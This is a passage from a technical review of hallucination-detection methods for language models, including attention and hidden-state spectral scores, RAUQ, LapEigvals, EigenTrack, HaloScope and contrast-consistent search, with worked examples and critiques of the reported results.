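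The Attention Score reached 0.80 with both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.75 with Llama-3 as the judge and 0.73 with Llama-2, which is no better than chance. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that SelfCheckGPT's stronger original results depended on using GPT-3 to both write and judge the text. The Attention Score falls short of the 0.83 that Manakul and colleagues obtained from GPT-3's own token probabilities. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the score detected about 9% of the false sentences.

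Giving the model the 20 other answers made little difference. Sriramanan and colleagues inserted each one into the prompt, recomputed the Attention Score and combined the results. This gave 0.79 with Llama-2 but required more computation.

### Running time

The speed advantage is more certain than the accuracy advantage. On one Nvidia A5000 processor, the Attention Score took 0.22 seconds per FAVA passage. The Hidden Score took longer, 2.72 seconds, because it requires a singular value decomposition. Both times cover all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, so a detector that uses one layer would take less time. INSIDE took 97.6 seconds and SelfCheckGPT took 75.9, including the time to sample extra answers.

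The paper's 450-fold speed-up is for the Attention Score compared with INSIDE. The Hidden Score is about 36 times faster than INSIDE. Plain token entropy took 0.23 seconds, so the Attention Score is no faster than the simplest baselines.

### What kinds of answer change the scores

FAVA's passages differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affect a score. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) varied one property at a time. They wrote questions with numerical answers on multiplication, historical dates and word counts, and put each answer into a fixed sentence, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then changed the number or another part of the exchange and recorded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by teacher forcing.

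The table shows the AUROC for the most severe version of each change, at the best layer for each score.

| Change to the correct answer | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, historical dates | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, word counts | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number, all topics mixed | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
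| Reply to a different question, all topics | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeated reply with conflicting numbers, all topics | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Reply cut short, all topics | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Wrong numbers were easy to detect in multiplication but hard to detect in word counts. Mixing the topics removed most of the signal, because the scores differed more between topics than between right and wrong answers. A threshold that works for arithmetic would flag or pass nearly everything on another topic. Irrelevant replies were much easier to detect than false ones.

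The results for repeated replies depend heavily on the formula. The Hidden Score separated these replies almost perfectly but with the wrong sign (AUROC 0.03). This is consistent with its formula, because a repeated phrase adds hidden states close to those already present. Matrix entropy, by contrast, rose for the same replies. However, repetition also makes a text longer, and length alone can change these scores.

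Yeats and colleagues reduced the effect of topic by comparing each answer with altered copies. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number, scored the six new texts, and calculated how many standard deviations the original score was from the mean of the new scores. When all topics were mixed and the errors were subtlest, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96 for the Hidden Score and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the Attention Score. The method needs no labels, but it requires seven forward passes, a known position for the answer, and plausible alternatives, which are easy to write for a number but much harder for a paragraph.

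### D-Score: counting the large singular values

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) replaces the log-determinant with a count. The D-Score is the number of singular values that are at least σ₁/τ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and τ is a chosen tolerance. If the singular values are 10, 4, 2.5 and 0.5 and τ is 5, the cut-off is 2 and the score is 3. Rescaling all the states doesn't affect the score, and neither do changes among the very small singular values that dominate the Hidden Score.

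Raimondi and colleagues give a more specific argument for the sign than LLM-Check does. They suggest that when a text contradicts what the model has learned, the hidden states represent both the claim and some counter-evidence, which occupies additional directions. They prove that the count rises by at least q if the counter-evidence adds q directions that are strong enough and perpendicular to the rest. The proof assumes that such directions exist, so the argument depends on the experiments. They acknowledge that a long or varied text could also add directions without containing any errors.

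On FAVA-Annotation, the D-Score had an AUROC of 0.629 on Llama-2-7B, 0.670 on Llama-3-8B and 0.639 on Vicuna-7B, compared with 0.571 to 0.584 for the Hidden Score. The paper claims the best results among the methods it compares, but its table leaves out the Attention Score, which did better on all three models in the LLM-Check study.

Another test gives the explanation limited support. Raimondi and colleagues asked each model directly whether a passage was hallucinated, then dropped the hallucinated passages that the model had failed to recognize. If the score reflects knowledge inside the model, it should work better on the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 on Llama-3-8B, but only from 0.639 to 0.655 on Vicuna-7B, and it didn't improve on Llama-2-7B.

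The D-Score fits no parameters, but it still needs labels. The reported results use the best layer for each model, and the paper recommends choosing the layer, τ and the decision threshold on a calibration set.

### RAUQ: attention to the previous token

The most thoroughly tested recent single-pass score is RAUQ. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it on nine models and twelve datasets. RAUQ uses entries of the attention maps directly, without eigenvalues. In Llama-3.1-8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues noticed that a few heads usually put a high weight on the previous token, and that this weight dropped at wrong words. Averaging over all heads largely hid the pattern.

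The computation has four steps:

1. In each layer, choose the head with the highest average weight on the previous token over the answer.
2. Give the first answer token a confidence c₁ equal to its probability p₁. For each later token, compute cᵢ = αpᵢ + (1 − α)aᵢcᵢ₋₁, where aᵢ is the chosen head's weight on the previous token.
3. Take the mean of −log cᵢ over the answer's tokens.
4. Take the highest result among the layers in the middle third of the model.

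Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, α is 0.2, and both attention weights are 0.6. The confidences are 0.90, 0.59 and 0.46, and the layer's uncertainty is 0.47. If the last attention weight falls to 0.1, the last confidence falls to 0.23 and the uncertainty rises to 0.70, but perplexity doesn't change.

The rules for choosing heads and layers need no labels, but Vazhentsev and colleagues chose α using a small set of data from outside the test sets. They kept it at 0.2 for all base models. For models trained to follow instructions, they set α to 0.9 and replaced the token's probability with a measure based on entropy. The attention term then has a weight of 0.1, so the score depends mostly on the model's output probabilities.

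They measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much average answer quality improves when a system rejects the most uncertain answers. Random rejection gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. RAUQ averaged 0.384 across question answering, summarization and translation on four base models, compared with 0.357 for perplexity, 0.241 for semantic entropy, 0.199 for EigenScore and 0.106 for the Attention Score. RAUQ added 0.3% to the running time, while semantic entropy added 450%.

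The Attention Score did much worse than perplexity here, although it had done much better on FAVA. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) also reported weak results for it, with AUROCs of roughly 0.49 to 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B on six question sets. One likely reason for the reversal is that the models in these later tests wrote their own answers, so perplexity measured each model's uncertainty about its own text, whereas on FAVA it measured how improbable another model's text was under Llama.

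Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried to fix the Attention Score. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average over the twelve datasets rose from 0.069 to 0.101 when they left out the prompt tokens, and to 0.144 when they also used only the selected heads. The full RAUQ score reached 0.413, so most of the improvement came from adding token probabilities and carrying confidence from one token to the next.

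## What do the Laplacian eigenvalues of attention maps add?

The Attention Score uses only the diagonal of each attention map, so it ignores how much attention a token receives from later tokens. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues introduced LapEigvals, which includes this information. They treat each map as a graph, compute its Laplacian matrix, and give the matrix's largest eigenvalues to a classifier trained on labelled answers. LapEigvals is therefore a supervised probe rather than a training-free score.

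### From an attention map to a Laplacian

A weighted directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows, each with a number. In an attention map, the points are tokens, and the number on the arrow between tokens i and j is Aᵢⱼ, the weight that token i puts on token j. Each token also has an arrow to itself.

The Laplacian of such a graph is L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds each point's degree, the total weight of its arrows. Every token gives out a total weight of one, so that total carries no information. Binkowski and colleagues therefore add up the weights that a token receives. Early tokens can receive attention from more tokens than late ones can, so they divide the sum by the number of tokens that can attend to token i. For a text of T tokens:

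dᵢ = (Aᵢ,ᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁,ᵢ + … + A_T,ᵢ) / (T − i + 1)

Subtracting A from a diagonal matrix leaves zeros above the diagonal, so L is lower-triangular like A. Its eigenvalues are again its diagonal entries, λᵢ = dᵢ − Aᵢᵢ, so the software only has to compute column averages.

The average dᵢ includes the token's weight on itself. If mᵢ is the average weight from the later tokens alone, the eigenvalue becomes:

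λᵢ = (mᵢ − Aᵢᵢ) × (T − i) / (T − i + 1)

An eigenvalue is therefore positive when later tokens attend to a token more, on average, than it attends to itself. The last token's eigenvalue is always zero, because no tokens follow it. The first token's eigenvalue is never positive, because that token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention weight is one.

The table applies this to the three-token map from the discussion of the Attention Score. The last two columns show the same map with the third token's weight of 0.5 on the second token instead of the first.

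| | Weight on itself | Average received, dᵢ | Eigenvalue | dᵢ after the move | Eigenvalue after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.27 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| Token 2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Token 3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The move leaves the Attention Score at −0.94 but changes two of the three Laplacian eigenvalues.

The prompt tokens' Laplacian eigenvalues depend on the answer, unlike their terms in the Attention Score, because the answer's tokens attend back to the prompt. A word in the question that gets a lot of attention from the answer's tokens has a higher eigenvalue than one that gets little.

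### The eigenvalues don't measure connectivity

Binkowski and colleagues suggest that hallucinations may come from bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens, and note that a graph's Laplacian can help describe bottlenecks. This connection is well known for undirected graphs, in which a link has the same weight in both directions. The smallest eigenvalue of an undirected graph's Laplacian is zero, and the second-smallest is close to zero if the graph nearly splits into two disconnected parts.

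Averaging each weight in the example map with its mirror image across the diagonal makes the map undirected. The links between the three tokens then have weights 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15, and the ordinary Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 0.58 and 0.92. If the third token attended only to itself, it would have no links to the others, and the second eigenvalue would fall to zero.

The eigenvalues in LapEigvals lack this property. Each one depends only on a token's attention weight on itself and the average weight it receives, regardless of which later tokens that weight comes from. The eigenvalues are best understood as a list of per-token statistics, so good detection results from them don't confirm the bottleneck explanation.

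Other detectors use more of the graph. CHARM, from *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, trains a graph neural network on the tokens and the attention between them. The paper includes a proof that such a network can reproduce earlier attention-based heuristics. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* uses spectral measures without a classifier to find errors in a model's calls to external tools. With Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold on one spectral measure at layer 26 caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls. That figure is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every call catches all the errors. A more balanced setting caught 86.1% of them, and 81.0% of the calls it flagged were errors. For a Mistral model, the paper highlights a different measure at layer 3, so the best choice again depends on the model.

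### A test of individual heads without a classifier

Before training anything, Binkowski and colleagues checked whether the eigenvalues differ between hallucinated and correct answers. For each attention head, they took the ten largest Laplacian eigenvalues from every answer and applied a Mann-Whitney U test, a test of whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. They did the same with the head's log-determinant, which is the Attention Score before averaging over heads.

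On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, 91% of attention heads showed a significant difference in Laplacian eigenvalues (p < 0.05), compared with 80% for the log-determinant. The gap was larger on CoQA, at 87% and 40%. The share was higher for the Laplacian eigenvalues in all 18 combinations of three models and six question sets, though sometimes by only one or two percentage points.

The comparison favours the Laplacian regardless of its quality, because the test treated each eigenvalue as a separate example and so had ten times as much data for the Laplacian as for the log-determinant. More data makes smaller differences statistically significant, but ten eigenvalues from the same answer are not independent.

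Statistical significance is also easy to reach here. The Mann-Whitney statistic is the AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs, and with 3,500 answers in each class, an AUROC of about 0.51 is enough for p < 0.05. A two-sided test also doesn't indicate whether a detector should flag high or low values. The test shows that many heads carry some signal, but it doesn't provide a training-free detector.

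### The trained detector

LapEigvals builds its prediction in five steps:

1. Record the attention maps of all heads in all layers for the prompt and the answer.
2. Compute the Laplacian eigenvalues for each head, sort them, and keep the k largest. Binkowski and colleagues tried values of k from 5 to 100.
3. Join the results into one list. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so k = 100 gives 102,400 numbers.
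4. Reduce the list to 512 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA).
5. Apply logistic regression, trained on answers with labels, to estimate whether the answer is hallucinated.

Sorting discards the tokens' positions, so the classifier can't distinguish a high eigenvalue in the question from one in a prompt example or the answer. The text must also have at least k tokens, and the experiments went no higher than k = 50 for question sets with shorter texts. *MMD-Flagger* (2025) uses the same eigenvalues without the optional PCA step because its statistic can handle many dimensions.

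Binkowski and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5 on six question sets of 817 to 10,000 questions each. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers the models generated as hallucinated or not, and the researchers dropped answers it couldn't classify, such as refusals. They trained on 80% of the answers to each question set and tested on the remaining 20%.

They gave the same classifier two simpler kinds of feature: the log-determinant of each head's attention map, and the k largest eigenvalues of the map itself, which are the highest weights that tokens put on themselves. The table shows the test AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B at a sampling temperature of 1.0.

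| Method | CoQA | HaluEval | NQ-Open | SQuAD v2 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score, no training | 0.493 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Log-determinants, trained | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
| Attention eigenvalues, trained | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| LapEigvals, trained | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

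Across the three models, LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of 18 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions were on TruthfulQA, whose test set has only about 160 answers, too few to separate methods that differ by 0.01 or 0.02. In the fourth, LapEigvals trailed by 0.001. Each AUROC comes from a single training run.

### Ablations and transfer

On TriviaQA, five Laplacian eigenvalues per head gave better results than 100 attention eigenvalues, so the advantage doesn't depend on a large number of features. LapEigvals also scored higher than the log-determinants with each of four prompts, with an AUROC of 0.882 to 0.895 compared with 0.842 to 0.860.

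Using every layer mattered more. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.1, the best single layer reached 0.780 on TriviaQA, while all layers together reached 0.872. The best layer also varied between models and question sets. All the trained methods did better on answers sampled at higher temperatures, even after Binkowski and colleagues balanced the number of correct and hallucinated answers, so part of the measured performance depends on how the answers were sampled.

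They also trained the classifier on one question set and tested it on another. Except with TruthfulQA, LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in every combination, and some of the other methods were close to chance. However, it had the smallest drop relative to its performance on the original question set in slightly less than half of the cases.

A classifier trained on one model can't be used on another with a different number of layers or heads, because the number of inputs changes. *CHORD* tests detectors across models, so it had to alter the features. It makes each attention map symmetric, computes a normalized Laplacian, takes the smallest non-trivial eigenvalues, and uses their mean and standard deviation over the heads in each layer. Unlike the original eigenvalues, these measure connectivity, so the "LapEigvals" results in *CHORD* are for a substantially different detector.

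### EigenTrack: hidden-state spectra over time

LapEigvals summarizes the whole text at once, while *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) follows the eigenvalues of hidden states as the model writes. At each step, it joins the hidden states from several layers into one vector per token and stacks the vectors of the N most recent tokens into a matrix. It then computes the covariance eigenvalues λᵢ = σᵢ²/N from the matrix's singular values σᵢ, without centring.

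The method reduces each window to 22 statistics, including the largest eigenvalues, the ratios between neighbouring eigenvalues, and the entropy of the spectrum. Two others use the Marchenko-Pastur law, a result from random matrix theory, to measure how far the spectrum is from what random noise would produce.

Suppose someone draws 400 vectors of 100 independent random numbers, each with a variance of one. The true covariance matrix has 100 eigenvalues equal to one, but the eigenvalues measured from the sample are spread out because the sample is finite. For N vectors with d coordinates and variance σ², the law states that the non-zero eigenvalues of a large matrix fall between two limits:

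σ²(1 − √q)² and σ²(1 + √q)², where q = d/N

Here q is 0.25, so the limits are 0.25 and 2.25. An eigenvalue of 5 would indicate that the vectors share a direction and aren't pure noise. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) uses the same reasoning to compress networks by keeping the directions whose eigenvalues stand out from the noise.

For 50 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, q is about 82. At most 50 eigenvalues are non-zero, and for noise with variance one they would lie between about 65 and 101. EigenTrack measures the distance from the law with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how improbable the observed eigenvalues are under the law, and the Wasserstein distance, which indicates how far they would have to move to match it.

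Ettori and colleagues hypothesize that hidden states lose structure during a hallucination, which brings their spectrum closer to that of noise. In their plots for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, hallucinated answers had a lower KL divergence from the law and higher entropy, which fits this hypothesis. However, the sum of the leading eigenvalues was also larger. A flatter spectrum usually gives the leading eigenvalues a smaller share of the total, so the total probably grew, perhaps because the hidden states were longer vectors.

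The law is also a rough baseline here because it assumes independent vectors. Neighbouring tokens are strongly related, so even correct text should be far from it.

A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, processes the sequence of statistics and learns from labelled answers. The version with a gated recurrent unit (GRU) worked best. The table compares its AUROC with that of other methods on questions from HaluEval.

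| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack with a GRU | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.894 |
| LapEigvals | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.871 |
| HaloScope | 0.820 | 0.827 | 0.861 |
| INSIDE (EigenScore) | 0.753 | 0.831 | 0.810 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.739 | 0.804 | 0.809 |

The labels make it hard to interpret these results as hallucination detection. For each passage, Ettori and colleagues asked the model the original question and an unrelated question written by another Llama model. They labeled answers to the original question as factual and answers to the unrelated one as hallucinated, and used a language model as a check. A classifier can therefore succeed by detecting that the question doesn't fit the passage. Yeats and colleagues found that a similar mismatch was much easier to detect than a wrong number.

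A second experiment supports this concern. EigenTrack also classified questions as general or about European law, and its AUROC was higher on this task for every model, at 0.855 to 0.958. The same statistics therefore respond strongly to a change of subject, which involves no error.

Ettori and colleagues recommend windows of 25 to 50 tokens. Shorter windows gave a somewhat higher AUROC but took longer to process. Performance started near chance and rose sharply within the first few tokens of the answer. They interpret this rise as an early warning of errors, but it could have a simpler cause, since an answer to an unrelated question may differ from a relevant one within its first few words.

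### How much comes from the features and how much from the labels

The LapEigvals experiments use the same information with and without training, so we can roughly separate the effect of training from that of the information. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six question sets at a temperature of 1.0.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score, no training | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
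| Log-determinants, trained | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Attention eigenvalues, trained | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| LapEigvals, trained | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Training a classifier on the separate log-determinants raised the average AUROC by about 0.24 over the Attention Score. Replacing them with Laplacian eigenvalues added about 0.035. Almost 90% of the total improvement came from using labels and keeping the heads separate, since labels let the classifier learn a weight for each head. Choosing the best layer for the untrained score closes only part of the gap. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raises the average from 0.54 to 0.60.

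Labels may help so much because a classifier can use them to learn the right sign and weight for each head. On TriviaQA, 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's heads had significantly different log-determinants for correct and hallucinated answers, yet summing the log-determinants gave an AUROC of only 0.53. This could happen if some heads have higher values for hallucinations and others have lower ones, because adding them would cancel much of the signal.

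Simpler features also work once labels are available. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far each head's attention is from uniform, without a Laplacian. The third token in the example map has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its KL divergence from equal weights is 0.07. If all its attention went to one token, the divergence would be 1.10. Logistic regression on these values was competitive with existing uncertainty measures across several datasets and model families.

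EigenTrack has no untrained version for a similar comparison, but its performance depends on the choice of classifier. With the same 22 statistics, replacing a plain recurrent network with a GRU raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the model. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain network reached only 0.853, below both LapEigvals and HaloScope. The choice of features also matters. With a GRU on that model, the best set of three statistics reached 0.789 and the worst 0.698. The best sets tended to include the distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law, but always alongside other statistics, so its separate contribution remains unknown.

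## Can hallucinations be separated using unlabelled answers?

Training on labelled answers improved the attention-based detectors far more than better features did, but someone has to produce the labels. Unlabelled answers are easy to collect because a deployed model produces them in normal use. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) proposed using them to train a detector. The method estimates which answers are false from their position among the other answers, then trains a classifier on those estimates.

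### How HaloScope labels its own training data

Du and colleagues treat a collection of unlabelled answers as a mixture of two groups:

P(unlabelled) = (1 − π) P(true) + π P(hallucinated)

Here π is the share of hallucinated answers, which the user doesn't know. The method has six steps:

1. Put each question before its answer, run the model over the text, and take the last token's hidden state at one layer. This gives one vector fᵢ per answer.
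2. Subtract the mean of all N vectors from each of them, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix F.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition F = UΣVᵀ. The first column of V, called v₁, is the direction along which the answers vary most. The next column is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on.
4. Score each answer by its squared projections on the top k directions, weighted by their singular values: ζᵢ = (1/k) Σ σⱼ⟨fᵢ, vⱼ⟩².
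5. Give answers with ζᵢ above a threshold T the provisional label "hallucinated", and give the rest the label "correct".
6. Train a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, to predict these labels from the hidden states.

The trained network alone scores new answers, so detection needs only one forward pass of the language model. Unlike EigenScore's matrix, F combines answers to many different questions.

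The weighting in step 4 strongly favours the leading directions. The average squared projection on direction j is σⱼ²/N, and step 4 multiplies this by σⱼ. The direction's average contribution is therefore proportional to σⱼ³, so doubling the singular value makes it eight times as large.

### Why the share of errors matters

Du and colleagues expect hallucinated answers to lie further from the mean than correct ones, because correct answers are usually the majority and the mean therefore lies close to them.

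For a one-dimensional example, suppose five correct answers lie at −1 and one hallucinated answer lies at +5. The mean is 0, so centring changes nothing, and the squared projections are 1 for the correct answers and 25 for the hallucinated one. Any threshold between 1 and 25 separates the two groups.

Now suppose three correct answers lie at −1 and three hallucinated answers lie at +1. The mean is again 0, but all six squared projections are 1. The score can't separate the groups, even though they don't overlap, because squaring discards which side of the mean each answer is on.

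More generally, if the two groups are a distance δ apart, centring moves the correct answers to −πδ and the hallucinated ones to (1 − π)δ. The table shows the squared projections for δ = 6 and the variance between the groups, π(1 − π)δ².

| Share hallucinated | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 32.49 | 1.71 |
| 17% (one in six) | 1 | 25 | 5 |
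| 30% | 3.24 | 17.64 | 7.56 |
| 50% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 70% | 17.64 | 3.24 | 7.56 |

When the error rate is above 50%, the order reverses, and the method labels correct answers "hallucinated". At very low error rates, the groups are easy to separate along the right direction, but rare errors create little variance, so the decomposition is less likely to rank that direction near the top. The method therefore works best when errors are common enough to shape the leading directions but still clearly in the minority.

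Real error rates are often less favourable. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to check sentences that six models wrote to continue Wikipedia articles. The share of false sentences was 30% for GPT-J-6B, 50% for both Falcon-40B and Llama-2-7B-chat, and 55% for Llama-2-13B-chat. Newer models make fewer errors on easy questions, but developers often need a detector for the hard ones.

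In real data, answers also vary within each group, which can help separate the groups. Suppose the correct answers lie at −1, 0 and 1 and the hallucinated ones at −3, 0 and 3. The groups are equally large and have the same mean, but the squared projections still give an AUROC of 0.72 because the hallucinated answers are more spread out. HaloScope can therefore work at a 50% error rate if false answers vary more than true ones, which the mixture model doesn't guarantee.

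The reversal above 50% may explain why Li and colleagues' benchmark version of HaloScope also uses labels to decide whether to flag high or low scores. Du and colleagues always flag high scores. A user without labels wouldn't know that the score needed reversing.

### The original results and the labels behind them

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on two model families, Llama-2-chat (2023) and OPT (2022). They used four question sets: TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions), TriviaQA (9,960 questions), CoQA (7,983 questions) and TyDiQA-GP (3,696 questions about a supplied passage). They counted an answer as correct if its BLEURT score, a learned measure of text similarity to the reference answer, was above 0.5.

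The table gives the AUROC for Llama-2-7B-chat. The CCS row is for a version that Du and colleagues trained on the model's own answers.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |
| CCS | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.804 |
| Perplexity | 0.568 | 0.721 | 0.695 | 0.785 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.557 | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.444 |
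| EigenScore | 0.519 | 0.740 | 0.717 | 0.464 |

HaloScope came first on all four datasets, but its lead over the next-best method was large only on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA-GP. On TriviaQA and CoQA, its AUROC was less than 0.02 above that of lexical similarity, which needs ten sampled answers. HaloScope also did best on OPT-6.7B, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81.

HaloScope fits its classifier without correctness labels, but for each question set, Du and colleagues reserved 100 labelled validation answers to choose the layer, the number of directions k and the threshold T. On TruthfulQA, this left 512 unlabelled answers for training. T fixes the share of training answers classified as hallucinated, so choosing it with labels supplies some information about π, which the user is supposed not to know.

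Du and colleagues also used labels to choose where in the layer to read the vectors. The output of the whole layer worked best for Llama, while the output of the feedforward network worked best for OPT-6.7B, by an AUROC difference of 0.04 to 0.05. They used the better location for each model. They seem to have chosen it on the test answers, because the AUROCs in this comparison match the main results.

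The paper claims that HaloScope nearly matches a supervised classifier. On TruthfulQA, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained with the true labels. The paper calls the classifier's result an upper bound, but the classifier was trained on only the same 512 answers as HaloScope, and more labelled answers would probably raise its score. The test set contains only about 200 answers, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

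An experiment with less training data shows the size of this noise. HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.733 with 100 unlabelled answers, 0.761 with 200, 0.730 with 400 and 0.755 with 500. Adding the last 12 answers raised it to 0.786. Twelve answers are unlikely to matter that much, and the increase is larger than the gap between HaloScope and the supervised classifier. The paper also doesn't compare HaloScope with a probe trained on just the 100 validation answers, which would have been useful because a user who follows its procedure must label those anyway.

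Other ablations support some of the design choices:

- Removing the singular-value weights lowered the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.04 across two models and two question sets.
- Adding up scores from every layer lowered it by 0.06 to 0.13, so the choice of layer matters much more than the weights.
- A moderate k worked better than a single direction.
- On all four question sets, the trained classifier did better than using ζ directly as the score. This is possible because the classifier can draw on parts of the hidden state outside the top k directions, and because it may average out some of the mistakes in the provisional labels.

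### Contrast-consistent search

HaloScope depends on truth being one of the main ways in which answers differ. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is designed to make this more likely by comparing two versions of the same statement. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS for yes-no questions.

CCS completes each question with both "Yes" and "No", so "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One version is true and the other is false, but neither is labelled. CCS records a hidden state for each version, then subtracts the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state. This removes the obvious difference between the two endings.

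A linear probe then turns each state into a probability that the text is true: p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs:

Loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one. The probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term adds a penalty unless at least one probability is close to zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

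The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping the two probabilities leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set. They also describe a way to choose without labels, using the logic of combined statements.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' direct answers, after an adjustment to balance them, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct answers and logistic regression. It also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues placed wrongly answered questions in the prompt. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

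These results come from classification tasks with two possible answers. Free-form answers have no natural opposite, so a developer has to construct one, for example by making two copies of each answer and adding "correct" to one and "incorrect" to the other.

### Do the leading directions encode truth?

The main objection to both methods is that they find whatever differs most between texts, which may not be their truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) supports this objection to CCS with a proof and several experiments.

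The proof starts with any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and a probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the others. Both terms of the loss are zero for every question, just as they are for a probe that tracks truth perfectly. The loss by itself therefore gives no reason to expect a trained probe to track truth, though the proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property or that training will find such a probe.

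The problem also arises in experiments. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla-70B, a DeepMind language model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, chance level. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering identified the added word instead, as did many of the CCS runs.

A more realistic change had a similar effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the unsupervised methods predicted her opinion rather than the tone of the review. In another test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, learned her opinion on the relevant examples.

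Farquhar and colleagues also note an earlier finding that plain principal component analysis of the differences between paired states is about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. This suggests that most of CCS's benefit comes from the pairs rather than from its consistency loss. Subtracting one version's hidden state from the other's cancels much of what they share, including the topic of the question. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent remaining difference may still not be the model's knowledge.

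HaloScope is more exposed to this problem because it has no pairs. Its vectors come from different questions, so differences in topic stay in the data. In the earlier example with one hallucinated answer in six, the errors created a variance of 5. If half of the questions were about sport and half about chemistry, and the topics were 5 units apart, the topic would create a variance of 6.25, and the direction of largest variance would reflect topic instead of errors.

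An even split between two topics would add the same amount to every score and do little harm as long as k is at least 2. A rare topic would do more harm. If only one question in six were about chemistry, the chemistry answers could lie far from the mean for the same reason the hallucinated answers did, and HaloScope would label them as hallucinated. Unusually long or unusually formatted answers could be mislabelled in the same way.

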